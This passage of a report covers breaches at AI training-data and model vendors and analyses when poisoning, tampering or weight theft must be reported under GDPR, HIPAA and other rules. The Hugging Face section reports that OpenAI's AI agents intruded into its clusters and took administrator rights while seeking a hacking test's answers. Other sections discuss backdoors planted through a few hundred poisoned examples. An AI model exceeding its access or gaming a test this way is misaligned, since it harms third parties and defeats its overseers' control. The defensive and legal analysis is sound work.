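Mercor is a US company that pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack on Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP attacked Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. In March 2026 the group used those credentials to publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). One release ran its hidden code when a program loaded the library, while the other ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Both collected keys and passwords for cloud accounts, databases and software-building systems, and sent them to the attackers'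 server.

The releases stayed online for roughly 40 minutes. Developers download LiteLLM about 97 million times a month, or around 90,000 times every 40 minutes on average, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Wiz's *The ROI of Agentic Remediation* mentions another malicious LiteLLM release, uploaded on 21 October.

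Mercor has confirmed little. It said that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had acted quickly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were working on it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It did not answer questions about the claims of Lapsus$, an extortion gang that security researchers believe works with TeamPCP.

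Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. The samples it posted appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The stolen files may include the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, one of whom sued Mercor on 1 April. The samples make some theft likely, but Lapsus$ was auctioning the data and so had reason to exaggerate how much it held. In early April it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

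Mercor's customers seem to have worried mostly about trade secrets, such as how they select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with the company, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports that anyone checked whether the datasets had changed. An intruder with a stolen key to Mercor's storage could have edited training examples if the key allowed writing, and Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few hundred altered examples can be enough to create a simple backdoor. There is no sign that this happened, but it can't be ruled out because the public accounts don't include the stolen keys' permissions.

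### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can publish or download models and datasets. A vendor looking for an open-weight base model would very likely go there first. In July 2026 an intruder got into the company's systems through a dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The attacker used the dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets for the site. One involved a loader, a small program that can accompany a dataset to tell a computer how to read it. The other involved a configuration file, in which the attacker hid instructions that the software carried out while filling in a template. The attack targeted the computer that processed the dataset, so unlike data poisoning in the usual sense, it did not require a model to train on the data.

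The intruder collected credentials from that computer and, over a weekend, moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked computers). OpenAI (2026) later acknowledged that its own AI agents were responsible and had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking skills.

According to Hugging Face, the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also verified that its published software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean.

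The finding about software is stronger than the finding about public models and datasets, because a company can check a package definitively by comparing it with a trusted copy or rebuilding it from the source code. How much weight to give the finding of no evidence of tampering in the public models and datasets depends on how thorough the search was, and Hugging Face's disclosure did not explain how it had checked them. That finding also does not cover the internal datasets, which are the ones the agents are known to have reached.

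The agents could probably have altered a good deal. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that they gained administrator rights across multiple clusters in under 13 hours, and an administrator can normally change files and running programs as well as read them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the agents may have had the access to send out an unauthorised package even though none went out, and that data may have left even though the logs that investigators reviewed showed no bulk copying. The agents were looking for test answers and had little to gain from altering a model, but the same access would have been very useful to an intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor in a popular base model.

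Much of the evidence came from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the log and separate real effects from decoys. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data. According to Dubach, it published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July that added detail on internal access and customer content.

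### Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test a model's performance, in a limited number of customer accounts. Some customers had stored keys to other services in those settings. At that point Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or training data (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

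On 23 October, in a second intrusion, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). On 9 November Fireworks published a much longer list of what the intruder had obtained: billing records and, from a small number of accounts, stored keys, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report).

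Incomplete weights could still reveal training data, because even a partly trained model can have memorised some records. A thief could also compare the model with the public base model it came from, if there was one. How much the thief could learn depends on how much of each file they have, which Fireworks' customers would need to find out.

The thieves were probably after access to AI models. Fireworks linked the attack to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more by 3 November. According to the public reports, the intruders were looking for stored keys, above all keys to AI models. Read and McCarthy traced two misused keys to one of the breached platforms. Someone had tested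 both within 30 minutes of the reported theft, and later used one to make about 800,000 calls to AI models in 30 hours.

People who make money this way have little reason to poison a customer's dataset. But they did run their own program on Fireworks' development machines, which takes more than read access. Neither Greig nor 杨 reports that Fireworks compared customers' datasets or weights with earlier copies. A customer who was training a model at the time would want to know whether it had before continuing from the same files. According to David, Fireworks had also not explained by 15 November how the intruder first obtained its credentials.

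Some of the stolen data came from customers of Fireworks' customers. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to analyse how people used its AI assistant. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks reported access to a small dataset, which contained only artificial test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks |
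| 4 November | Notion deleted all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirmed the final dataset, which contained chat transcripts |
| 9 November | Notion contacted the affected customers |

The transcripts came from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where its customers work. Notion said that for most of the transcripts, nothing outside the text linked a chat to its author or workspace. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) points out that this helps only if the text itself contains no names, contracts or passwords. Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion learned during the investigation that Fireworks had kept some. The intruders also obtained data that Notion's customers had volunteered for training experiments.

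Uber also traced a theft to Fireworks. An intruder used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts did not go off, according to David.

### From stolen training data to tampered software

Cursor, which makes a programming tool with a built-in AI assistant, was the third company to trace an incident to Fireworks. Its *An update on our recent security incident* describes how the theft of training data led directly to tampering.

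Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of users' sessions with Cursor's coding agent. Cursor had permission to train models on these records. The intruder obtained the key and copied the records. Cursor normally removes credentials from such records but had missed a small number, and the intruder used these to get into other services that Cursor's staff relied on. There the intruder found old source code, customer support conversations and more credentials.

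On 29 October the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place malicious copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in the store where Cursor's users download extensions. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The original theft was much smaller, exposing the session records of fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode and the API credentials of fewer than 0.01% of customers.

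The key that Cursor gave Fireworks was read-only, so the intruder couldn't use it to alter the training records. But that restriction didn't limit what the intruder could do with passwords found in them. If an engineer at the hospitals' vendor had left a password in a training log, someone allowed only to read the logs could gain permission to release a new detector.

Cursor published more than the other companies about what the attacker had not changed. It checked that every other extension in its store was authentic and then rebuilt the store. It also said that its own application comes from a separate code system that the intruder never entered, and that the keys it uses to sign new releases had not leaked. These checks cover only software. The reason to think the training records were not changed is that the key was read-only. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single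 intrusion caused the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion.

### Microsoft's writable link

In the 2023 Microsoft case mentioned earlier, the company's AI researchers published a link so that anyone could download their image-recognition models. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, reported that the link gave outsiders full control of the entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and internal messages.

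The exposure had begun in 2020, so for about three years any visitor who noticed it could have replaced a model file with a malicious one without breaking in. The files were in a format that can carry hidden code, so an attacker could have used a replacement to take over the computer of anyone who loaded it.

Microsoft cancelled the link, which it said had exposed no customer data. That statement addresses confidentiality, but not whether people who downloaded the models received the files that the researchers had originally posted.

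### What the companies checked

| Case | Entry point | What outsiders reached | What they could have altered | Reported checks | Not established publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A download link with full control | 38 terabytes open to anyone with the link | Public model files | No exposure of customer data | Whether anyone replaced a model file |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Malicious LiteLLM releases | Unconfirmed; thieves claimed four terabytes | Training data, if the stolen keys allowed writing | Outside investigation under way in April | What the thieves took; whether any dataset changed |
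| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Internal datasets and credentials | Probably much of what the clusters stored | Software clean; no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets | Whether internal datasets changed |
| Fireworks, October 2026 | Misused credentials, then a cloud provider | Keys, billing records, chat transcripts, parts of datasets, incomplete weights | Possibly datasets and weights | Outside investigation of the intrusions | How the intruder got the credentials; whether any dataset or weights changed |
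| Cursor, October 2026 | A key issued to Fireworks | Training records, old source code, support data | Extensions, two versions of which the intruder did replace | All other extensions authentic; application code not reached | Whether the same intruder was behind the other Fireworks thefts |

Only Hugging Face and Cursor reported the results of a search for tampering, and neither included the evidence an outsider would need to repeat the search, such as checksums from before and after the intrusion. When Read and McCarthy reviewed the October incidents at other platforms, they found that detailed technical information was not yet available for most of them.

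One reason may be that theft is easier to notice than tampering. Stolen records turn up on leak sites and thieves run up bills with stolen keys, but an altered label goes unnoticed until someone traces a model's mistake back to it. A company also can't check for alterations unless it kept a trusted copy of the data, or at least a list of checksums, somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. If the hospitals' vendor had neither, it could truthfully report no evidence of tampering without having checked any scans.

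## When is an attack on a model a personal data breach that must be reported?

Under the GDPR, theft and tampering can be personal data breaches, but tampering counts only if it affects personal data. An attack that corrupts a diagnostic model may therefore fall outside the reporting rules, even though a clerk who opens a neighbour's medical file without permission has caused a breach.

### What the GDPR requires

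Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and the UK GDPR uses the same one.

*AI, Data and Breaches* (Brimsted, 2025), a guide for companies that buy or sell AI tools, includes data poisoning among the unfamiliar forms a breach can take. Brimsted adds that when an AI tool produces false information about a patient, such as a corrupted scan, this may be a breach if a security failure caused it, but not if the model made a mistake.

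Articles 33 and 34 set the duties that follow, which depend on the risk to people:

| Risk from the breach | What the hospitals must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Keep an internal record | None stated |
| Some risk | Also notify the data protection authority | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| High risk likely | Also tell the people whose data was involved | Without undue delay |

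The vendor, as a processor, must tell the hospitals about a breach without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no fixed deadline in hours for this. The 20 hospitals are joint controllers, so the duty to notify the authority applies to each of them, although Brimsted notes that they should agree which one will send the notification. They can send the details in stages if they don't have them all within 72 hours.

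Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, the 72 hours begin when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, meaning it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The organisation may investigate briefly first. In the Fireworks case, Notion received a warning on 6 November and confirmation on 8 November. A hospital that received the same messages from its vendor would have to notify the authority by 9 November if the warning made it aware of a breach, or by 11 November if only the confirmation did.

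Tampering can go unnoticed for months. The hospitals' general duty to keep data secure gives them a reason to look for altered records, but the 72-hour reporting deadline doesn't, because the 72 hours start only when someone discovers the tampering.

### Five attacks on the hospital model

| Attack | Is it a personal data breach? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the scans | Yes | How easily the thief could identify patients |
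| Copying the weights | Disputed | Whether the weights contain personal data |
| Relabelling real scans | Yes | How much risk the false labels create, and for whom |
| Adding invented scans | Often unclear | Whether the intruder also read or changed real records |
| Poisoning the model so that it leaks | Yes, once someone obtains personal data | Whether anyone has used the leak |

Copying the scans is the simplest case. The thief has health data about a very large number of people, so the hospitals would almost certainly have to notify the authority and probably the patients. Under Article 34, the hospitals don't have to tell patients if encryption makes the data unreadable to the thief. This exception wouldn't apply if the thief used the vendor's storage key, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with a valid key.

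Since the scans carry no names, the vendor might argue that a thief couldn't tell whose they were. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument about pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace direct identifiers such as names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who wrote them.

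The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But it also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB, not Deloitte, could identify them when it collected their comments.

The Court applied the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. It did not rule on breach reporting. If the same reasoning applies to breaches, the hospitals have suffered a personal data breach whenever they can match the stolen scans to patients, even if the thief can't. The thief's ability to identify patients would still affect the risk, and therefore whether the hospitals have to notify anyone.

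Relabelling a real patient's scan from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" alters health data about that patient, so it fits the definition too. The risk is harder to judge, because if the intruder changed only the training copy, the patient's medical record is still correct and the patient may suffer no harm. The people most at risk are future patients, whose pneumonia the retrained detector may miss.

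Articles 33 and 34 refer to risks to "natural persons", meaning any people, so the hospitals should probably include future patients when they assess the risk. But Article 34 requires them to tell only the people whose data was involved in the breach. They might have to write to 300 patients whose old scans the intruder relabelled, but Article 34 would not require them to contact someone whose pneumonia the detector missed as a result.

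### Why invented records are the hardest case

Almada's *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* is a training course that the EDPB commissioned, but it does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. Its chapter *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of poisoning in which a hacker adds mislabelled exams to a hospital's database, and a diagnostic model trained on them classifies ill patients as healthy. The example does not specify whether the exams belong to real patients, which may determine whether the attack must be reported as a personal data breach.

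Suppose an intruder plants the grey-square backdoor in the hospital model by adding 250 computer-generated chest X-rays. These scans aren't personal data because they contain no information about a real person, and adding them doesn't destroy, change or disclose any real record. The next version of the detector might miss real cases of pneumonia, but on a literal reading of Article 4(12) there has been no personal data breach.

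The hospitals might still conclude that the intruder's access was itself a personal data breach. The vendor's storage key lets its holder read real scans as well as add false ones, and unauthorised access to personal data is enough for a breach. This is probably the strongest argument, but it depends on the facts. A hospital's upload system might let a user add scans without opening any, and the logs might show that the intruder only added scans.

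The answer also changes if the intruder files an invented scan under a real patient's number. False information about an identifiable person is still personal data, and the scan changes what is recorded about that patient's health.

The detector's false results might also count as a breach. If a patient's scan has the grey square and the backdoored detector scores it 0.03, the hospital now holds false health data about that patient. Brimsted's example of the corrupted scan supports treating this as a breach, since a security failure caused the error. But the patient had no correct score for the intruder to alter, so this interpretation stretches the definition. It also doesn't apply if the vendor finds the poison before anyone uses the backdoor.

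Finally, if the weights contain personal data, training on the invented scans has altered them. This seems the weakest argument, because legitimate retraining also alters the weights every month, and the hospitals would struggle to show that the invented scans had changed information about any particular patient.

### When poisoning causes a leak

Poisoning that makes a model leak private information involves at least two events, the poisoning and the leak, which may be weeks apart. Suppose an intruder adds poisoned records on 10 March, the vendor releases the retrained model on 1 April, and the intruder uses it to obtain a patient's private information on 5 May.

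If the vendor finds the poison in March, nothing has leaked, and the hospitals face the same questions as with any other false records. If it finds the poison in mid-April, the model can reveal private information but nobody has yet obtained any. By 6 May there has been an unauthorised disclosure, which is clearly a breach. The hospitals may be unable to tell whether anyone has obtained private information, because a membership test can look like an ordinary query and a thief with the weights leaves no log.

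The case for calling poisoning a breach also depends on what the attacker inserts. In Tramèr and colleagues' attack, the intruder adds mislabelled copies of the target's own record. In the hospital model, each copy would be false health data about a real patient, so the hospitals would have a better case for calling it a breach before any leak occurred. The random numbers that Al Mamun and colleagues used as decoys are harder to classify, because they belong to nobody but appear next to a real person's name.

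A successful membership test gives the attacker information about an identifiable person, even though the attacker already had the scan. The risk depends on what membership reveals, as in the tuberculosis clinic example.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

If the weights contain no personal data, copying them can't be a personal data breach, however valuable they are. European authorities have disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data.

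The EDPB answered a request from the Irish authority in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. According to the EDPB (2024), information about people in the training data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model
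- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not

The test covers all means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on factors such as cost, available technology and what other information an attacker might have. National authorities decide case by case, taking the opinion into account.

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had reached a different conclusion in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (HmbBfDI, 2024). It argued that large language models store no personal data, so merely storing one isn't processing under the GDPR. It presented this as a contribution to the debate and gave two main reasons.

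The first concerns how language models represent text. They break it into tokens, so the invented name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that describe how these fragments relate to one another across the training text. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each has a specific link to a person or a person's property. HmbBfDI sees no such link in word fragments or the relationships between them.

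The second reason is based on the Court's case law, under which a person is identifiable only by means that are lawful and don't take disproportionate time, money or work. HmbBfDI argued that extraction attacks require expertise, may be illegal, and usually require the original training data to check whether an output is real or invented.

The argument about fragments is not very convincing, because an ordinary text file also consists of small units that mean nothing by themselves, and its information lies in their arrangement. HmbBfDI replies that a file can return the exact original, whereas a language model creates new text and can never reproduce its whole training set. But a model can expose one person without reproducing the whole set. The EDPB points out that information can relate to someone even when its encoding hides the connection.

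The argument about effort is stronger for ordinary users than for thieves. Someone who has stolen the weights has already broken the law and can run as many tests as they can afford. They would still struggle to check whether an output is genuine, unless they also copied the training data, in which case they already have the records. However, the EDPB's concept of extracted personal data includes inaccurate data that a model has inferred, and a false claim that a named patient has HIV could still harm the patient.

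Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) argue in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* that language models memorise some of the personal data they are trained on, so the GDPR still applies after training. Denmark's data protection authority, by contrast, compared an AI model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions drawn from personal data but not the data itself. HmbBfDI cites this 2023 guidance in support of its own view.

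Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, is closer to the EDPB's position. When it opened a consultation in July 2025, it stated that AI models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025). It considers complete anonymisation generally "not reliably possible", according to *The stakes of data memorization in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

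Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, presented the results of that consultation for the BfDI, which have no legal force. Of the 30 submissions, one-sixth held that language models are never anonymous, one-sixth held that they always are, and two-thirds preferred to decide case by case according to risk. Both the "never" and "always" groups included public bodies. Thirty-seven percent of responses rated the danger of extraction as real or high, and 27% rated it as low.

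### Applying the test to the pneumonia detector

The HmbBfDI's paper covers only language models, so it doesn't settle the status of an image model such as the pneumonia detector. The EDPB's opinion covers any model trained on personal data.

The detector's best-documented privacy weakness is membership inference. The EDPB lists it among the attacks organisations should test for. HmbBfDI disregards it because it shows only that a record was probably used in training and doesn't extract the record. The EDPB's approach seems to fit the GDPR better, since personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including "this person was a patient here".

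The EDPB's test also requires the risk to be insignificant for every person, so a low average risk isn't enough. If the hospital model's scans came from 500,000 patients and only 1 in 10,000 were as exposed as the worst cases in Knolle and colleagues' study, that would still be 50 people.

Stealing the weights can also undermine an earlier finding that a model was anonymous. An authority may accept lighter testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, though the EDPB also expects organisations to consider unintended disclosure.

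The burden of proof falls on the hospitals. They need records of how they trained the detector and which attacks they tested. Passing a test is evidence only that the detector resists the attack tested. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the hospitals took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that they failed in their duty to demonstrate compliance.

Without good patient-level tests, the hospitals should therefore treat stolen weights as a personal data breach. They may not have to write to every patient. If an attacker would need a copy of a patient's scan and could learn only that the patient had an X-ray, the hospitals might reasonably conclude that the risk was below the "high" threshold. The theft of a language model trained on named doctors' notes would be much more serious, given how much text Ronaghi and colleagues recovered from one.

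### How HIPAA differs

If the 20 hospitals were in the United States, HIPAA would apply. Its definition of a breach covers the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of protected health information, but not its alteration. To count as a breach, the act must also violate the privacy rules and compromise the information's security or privacy.

HIPAA instead includes unauthorised modification in its definition of a "security incident", a broader category that also covers interference with a computer system. This category isn't restricted to data about real patients, so it would cover the 250 invented scans more clearly than the GDPR does. But the resulting duties are much weaker. The vendor must report the incident to the hospitals, which must respond to it and document it but don't have to tell patients or HHS unless it is also a breach.

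Tampering with personal records in training data will often be a breach in practice, because an intruder who changes a record has usually had access to it. The US Department of Health and Human Services' 2016 guidance on ransomware may also support this view. It treats the encryption of patients' records by criminals as a breach because they have taken control of the information, whether or not they copied it. An intruder who overwrites the labels on those records has arguably taken control of them too, although the guidance doesn't discuss training data.

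HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Its assessment must consider at least four factors:

- what kind of information was involved and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used it or received it
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

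The hospital model's scans would still fall under these rules if the hospitals removed only patients' names, because HIPAA's standard list of identifiers to remove also includes the exact dates of a patient's care, which the scan store keeps. Instead of removing everything on the list, the hospitals could ask a qualified expert to certify that the risk of identification is very small.

Whether a theft of model weights must be reported again depends on whether the weights contain patients' information. In its January 2025 proposal to revise the HIPAA Security Rule, HHS stated that the rules protect electronic health information in AI training data, prediction models and algorithm data that a covered organisation maintains. HHS therefore accepts that a model can contain protected information, but it doesn't provide a test like the EDPB's for deciding when one does.

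The deadlines are also longer than in Europe. Hospitals must notify affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, they must notify HHS within the same period. They can report smaller breaches to HHS after the end of the year.

### Other reporting duties

Several other laws apply to harm or security failures whether or not personal data is involved. The table gives their main deadlines and their status in December 2026.

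| Rules | What triggers a report | Main deadlines | Status | Does theft of weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or disruption of critical infrastructure | No practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Only if it leads to a serious incident |
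| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; 2 to 15 days for other incidents | Voluntary, but the underlying legal duty already applies | Yes, explicitly |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Significant incidents at organisations such as hospitals and cloud providers | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report about a month later | Applies through national laws | Yes, if the incident is significant |
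| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in digital products | Warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report later | Reporting began on 11 September 2026 | Only if it affects the product's security |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device failures that caused or might cause death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | In force | Not by itself |
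| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 | Only if it results in death or injury |

The code of practice treats the theft of weights as a serious security breach without requiring proof that anyone was harmed. SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights, as well as changing or stealing them, but only when someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer might therefore have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days, but not under SB 53. Neither set of rules would normally apply to the pneumonia detector, which is far smaller than the models they cover.

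NIS2 is more useful to the hospitals because it covers incidents that compromise the integrity, authenticity or confidentiality of any data, whether or not it is personal. Adding 250 invented scans could be reportable if it caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable harm to people. Stealing weights, even ones that contain no personal data, could also be reportable if it could cause a large enough financial loss.

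The device rules deal most directly with a detector that misses pneumonia. Its manufacturer must report a malfunction that might have led to serious harm, even if no patient was hurt. The manufacturer could be the vendor or the hospitals, depending on how they developed the detector. A backdoor that hides pneumonia would probably meet this reporting standard. In the United States, device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred.

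Article 73 will add fairly little for medical devices covered by the EU's device rules. It requires reports about these devices only when an incident violates fundamental rights, and leaves physical harm to the device rules. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts these devices. It matters more for other software, such as programming tools, where it covers incidents that could introduce malicious code into a product.

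One attack on the hospital model could therefore require reports to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity authority and a medical device regulator, each with its own deadline. The earliest report might be due within 24 hours, before anyone knew whether the intruder had read any real scans.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change some of these duties. The part that postponed the AI Act's deadlines has been in force since July 2026, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but the part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then agree on a text with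 the governments.

The Council would extend the deadline for notifying the authority from 72 to 96 hours and change which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The Commission had proposed an EU-wide portal for reporting incidents. The Council prefers one entry point in each country, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) explains. A single national entry point could save the hospitals some duplicate paperwork, though hospitals in several countries might still need to use several portals.

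The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, which could have made it easier to argue that stolen weights or pseudonymised scans fall outside the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council rejected this change and kept the existing definition. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had also opposed it.

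For tampering, the proposed change to the reporting threshold probably matters more than the extra 24 hours. Organisations must currently notify the authority unless a breach is unlikely to create a risk. The Commission proposed requiring notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk. If the hospitals judged that some relabelled scans or a stolen copy of the detector created only a moderate risk, they would still have to record the breach but not report it.

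## Do privacy protections make poisoning harder to catch?

Data protection law may make tampering harder to find, though it also determines when hospitals must report it. A hospital often has to compare many patients' data to spot poisoned records, and privacy rules restrict this. Secure aggregation, a safeguard for federated learning, hides some of the evidence completely. Differential privacy, however, can limit the harm that poisoned records do.

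### The case against privacy law

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues argue that HIPAA and the GDPR discourage the analysis that would reveal poisoning. They reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, usually with a success rate of 60% or more. The attacks took place in laboratories, often on everyday photographs rather than medical images. The team also favoured studies that reported reproducible attacks, so the success rates don't show how often a real attempt would work.

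They then invented eight attacks on health systems. In the one most relevant to privacy law, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months. The fake patients describe unusual heart symptoms, dismiss them as stress and mention a recent change of diet. An AI scribe, which writes up consultations, accurately records what they say. The health system later retrains its diagnostic models on these records, which biases the models. The attack requires no break-in, and each visit looks ordinary, so an analyst could see the pattern only by comparing visits by hundreds of apparently unrelated people.

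Abtahi and colleagues estimate that paying these people would cost $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. The attack would also depend on hundreds of people keeping quiet. It is better suited to text records than to the pneumonia detector's X-rays, because a healthy actor's chest X-ray would look healthy and be labeled correctly.

By one estimate, a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning of a pneumonia detector, and more than a year to detect the fake patients, if it ever did. These figures are expert judgements rather than measurements, and they don't separate the delay caused by privacy law from other delays. The longest estimate, three to five years, is for a poisoned system that allocates organ transplants, where small patient numbers and slow outcomes would hinder detection regardless of privacy law.

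Abtahi and colleagues propose a defence that runs several different models on the same cases and looks for unusual patterns of disagreement. The hospitals could compare the current detector with its two previous versions, and investigate if the newest one's results for elderly patients suddenly differed from the others'. The researchers present this as an unvalidated concept and haven't assessed how much computing it needs or how often it raises false alarms. The comparison would probably miss the grey-square backdoor until someone used it, because all the versions would agree on ordinary scans.

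### What the law allows

Abtahi and colleagues qualify their legal argument by accepting that both laws permit data use for health-care operations and legitimate security purposes. They describe the obstacles as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". The laws support this more cautious version of the argument.

Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises processing personal data for network and information security as a legitimate interest if it is strictly necessary and proportionate. This includes protecting stored data against malicious acts that compromise its integrity, and false labels fit that description well. But a recital only helps people interpret the law, so the hospitals would still need a legal basis in the GDPR's articles. Public hospitals can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, but they could probably rely on their legal duty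 to keep data secure.

Because the scans are health data, the hospitals would also need one of the GDPR's exceptions for such data. Abtahi and colleagues cite the public health exception, which extends to the quality and safety of health care. That exception requires a basis in EU or national law, so whether the hospitals can use it may differ between countries.

The researchers also argue that the GDPR requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. This overstates Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and has exceptions besides consent. Software that flags 250 scans for a radiologist to check makes no such decision about a patient, though software that refused appointments to suspected fake patients might.

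Under HIPAA, hospitals can use patients' records without asking permission for "health care operations", which include quality assessment, auditing and fraud detection. A search for poisoned training data would probably qualify. HIPAA's provisions on board approval concern research, although Abtahi and colleagues list ethics-board approval among the conditions for using data in operations or research. A business associate may combine several hospitals' data to analyse their operations if its contracts allow this, so the vendor could search all 20 hospitals' scans together, using no more patient information than it needs.

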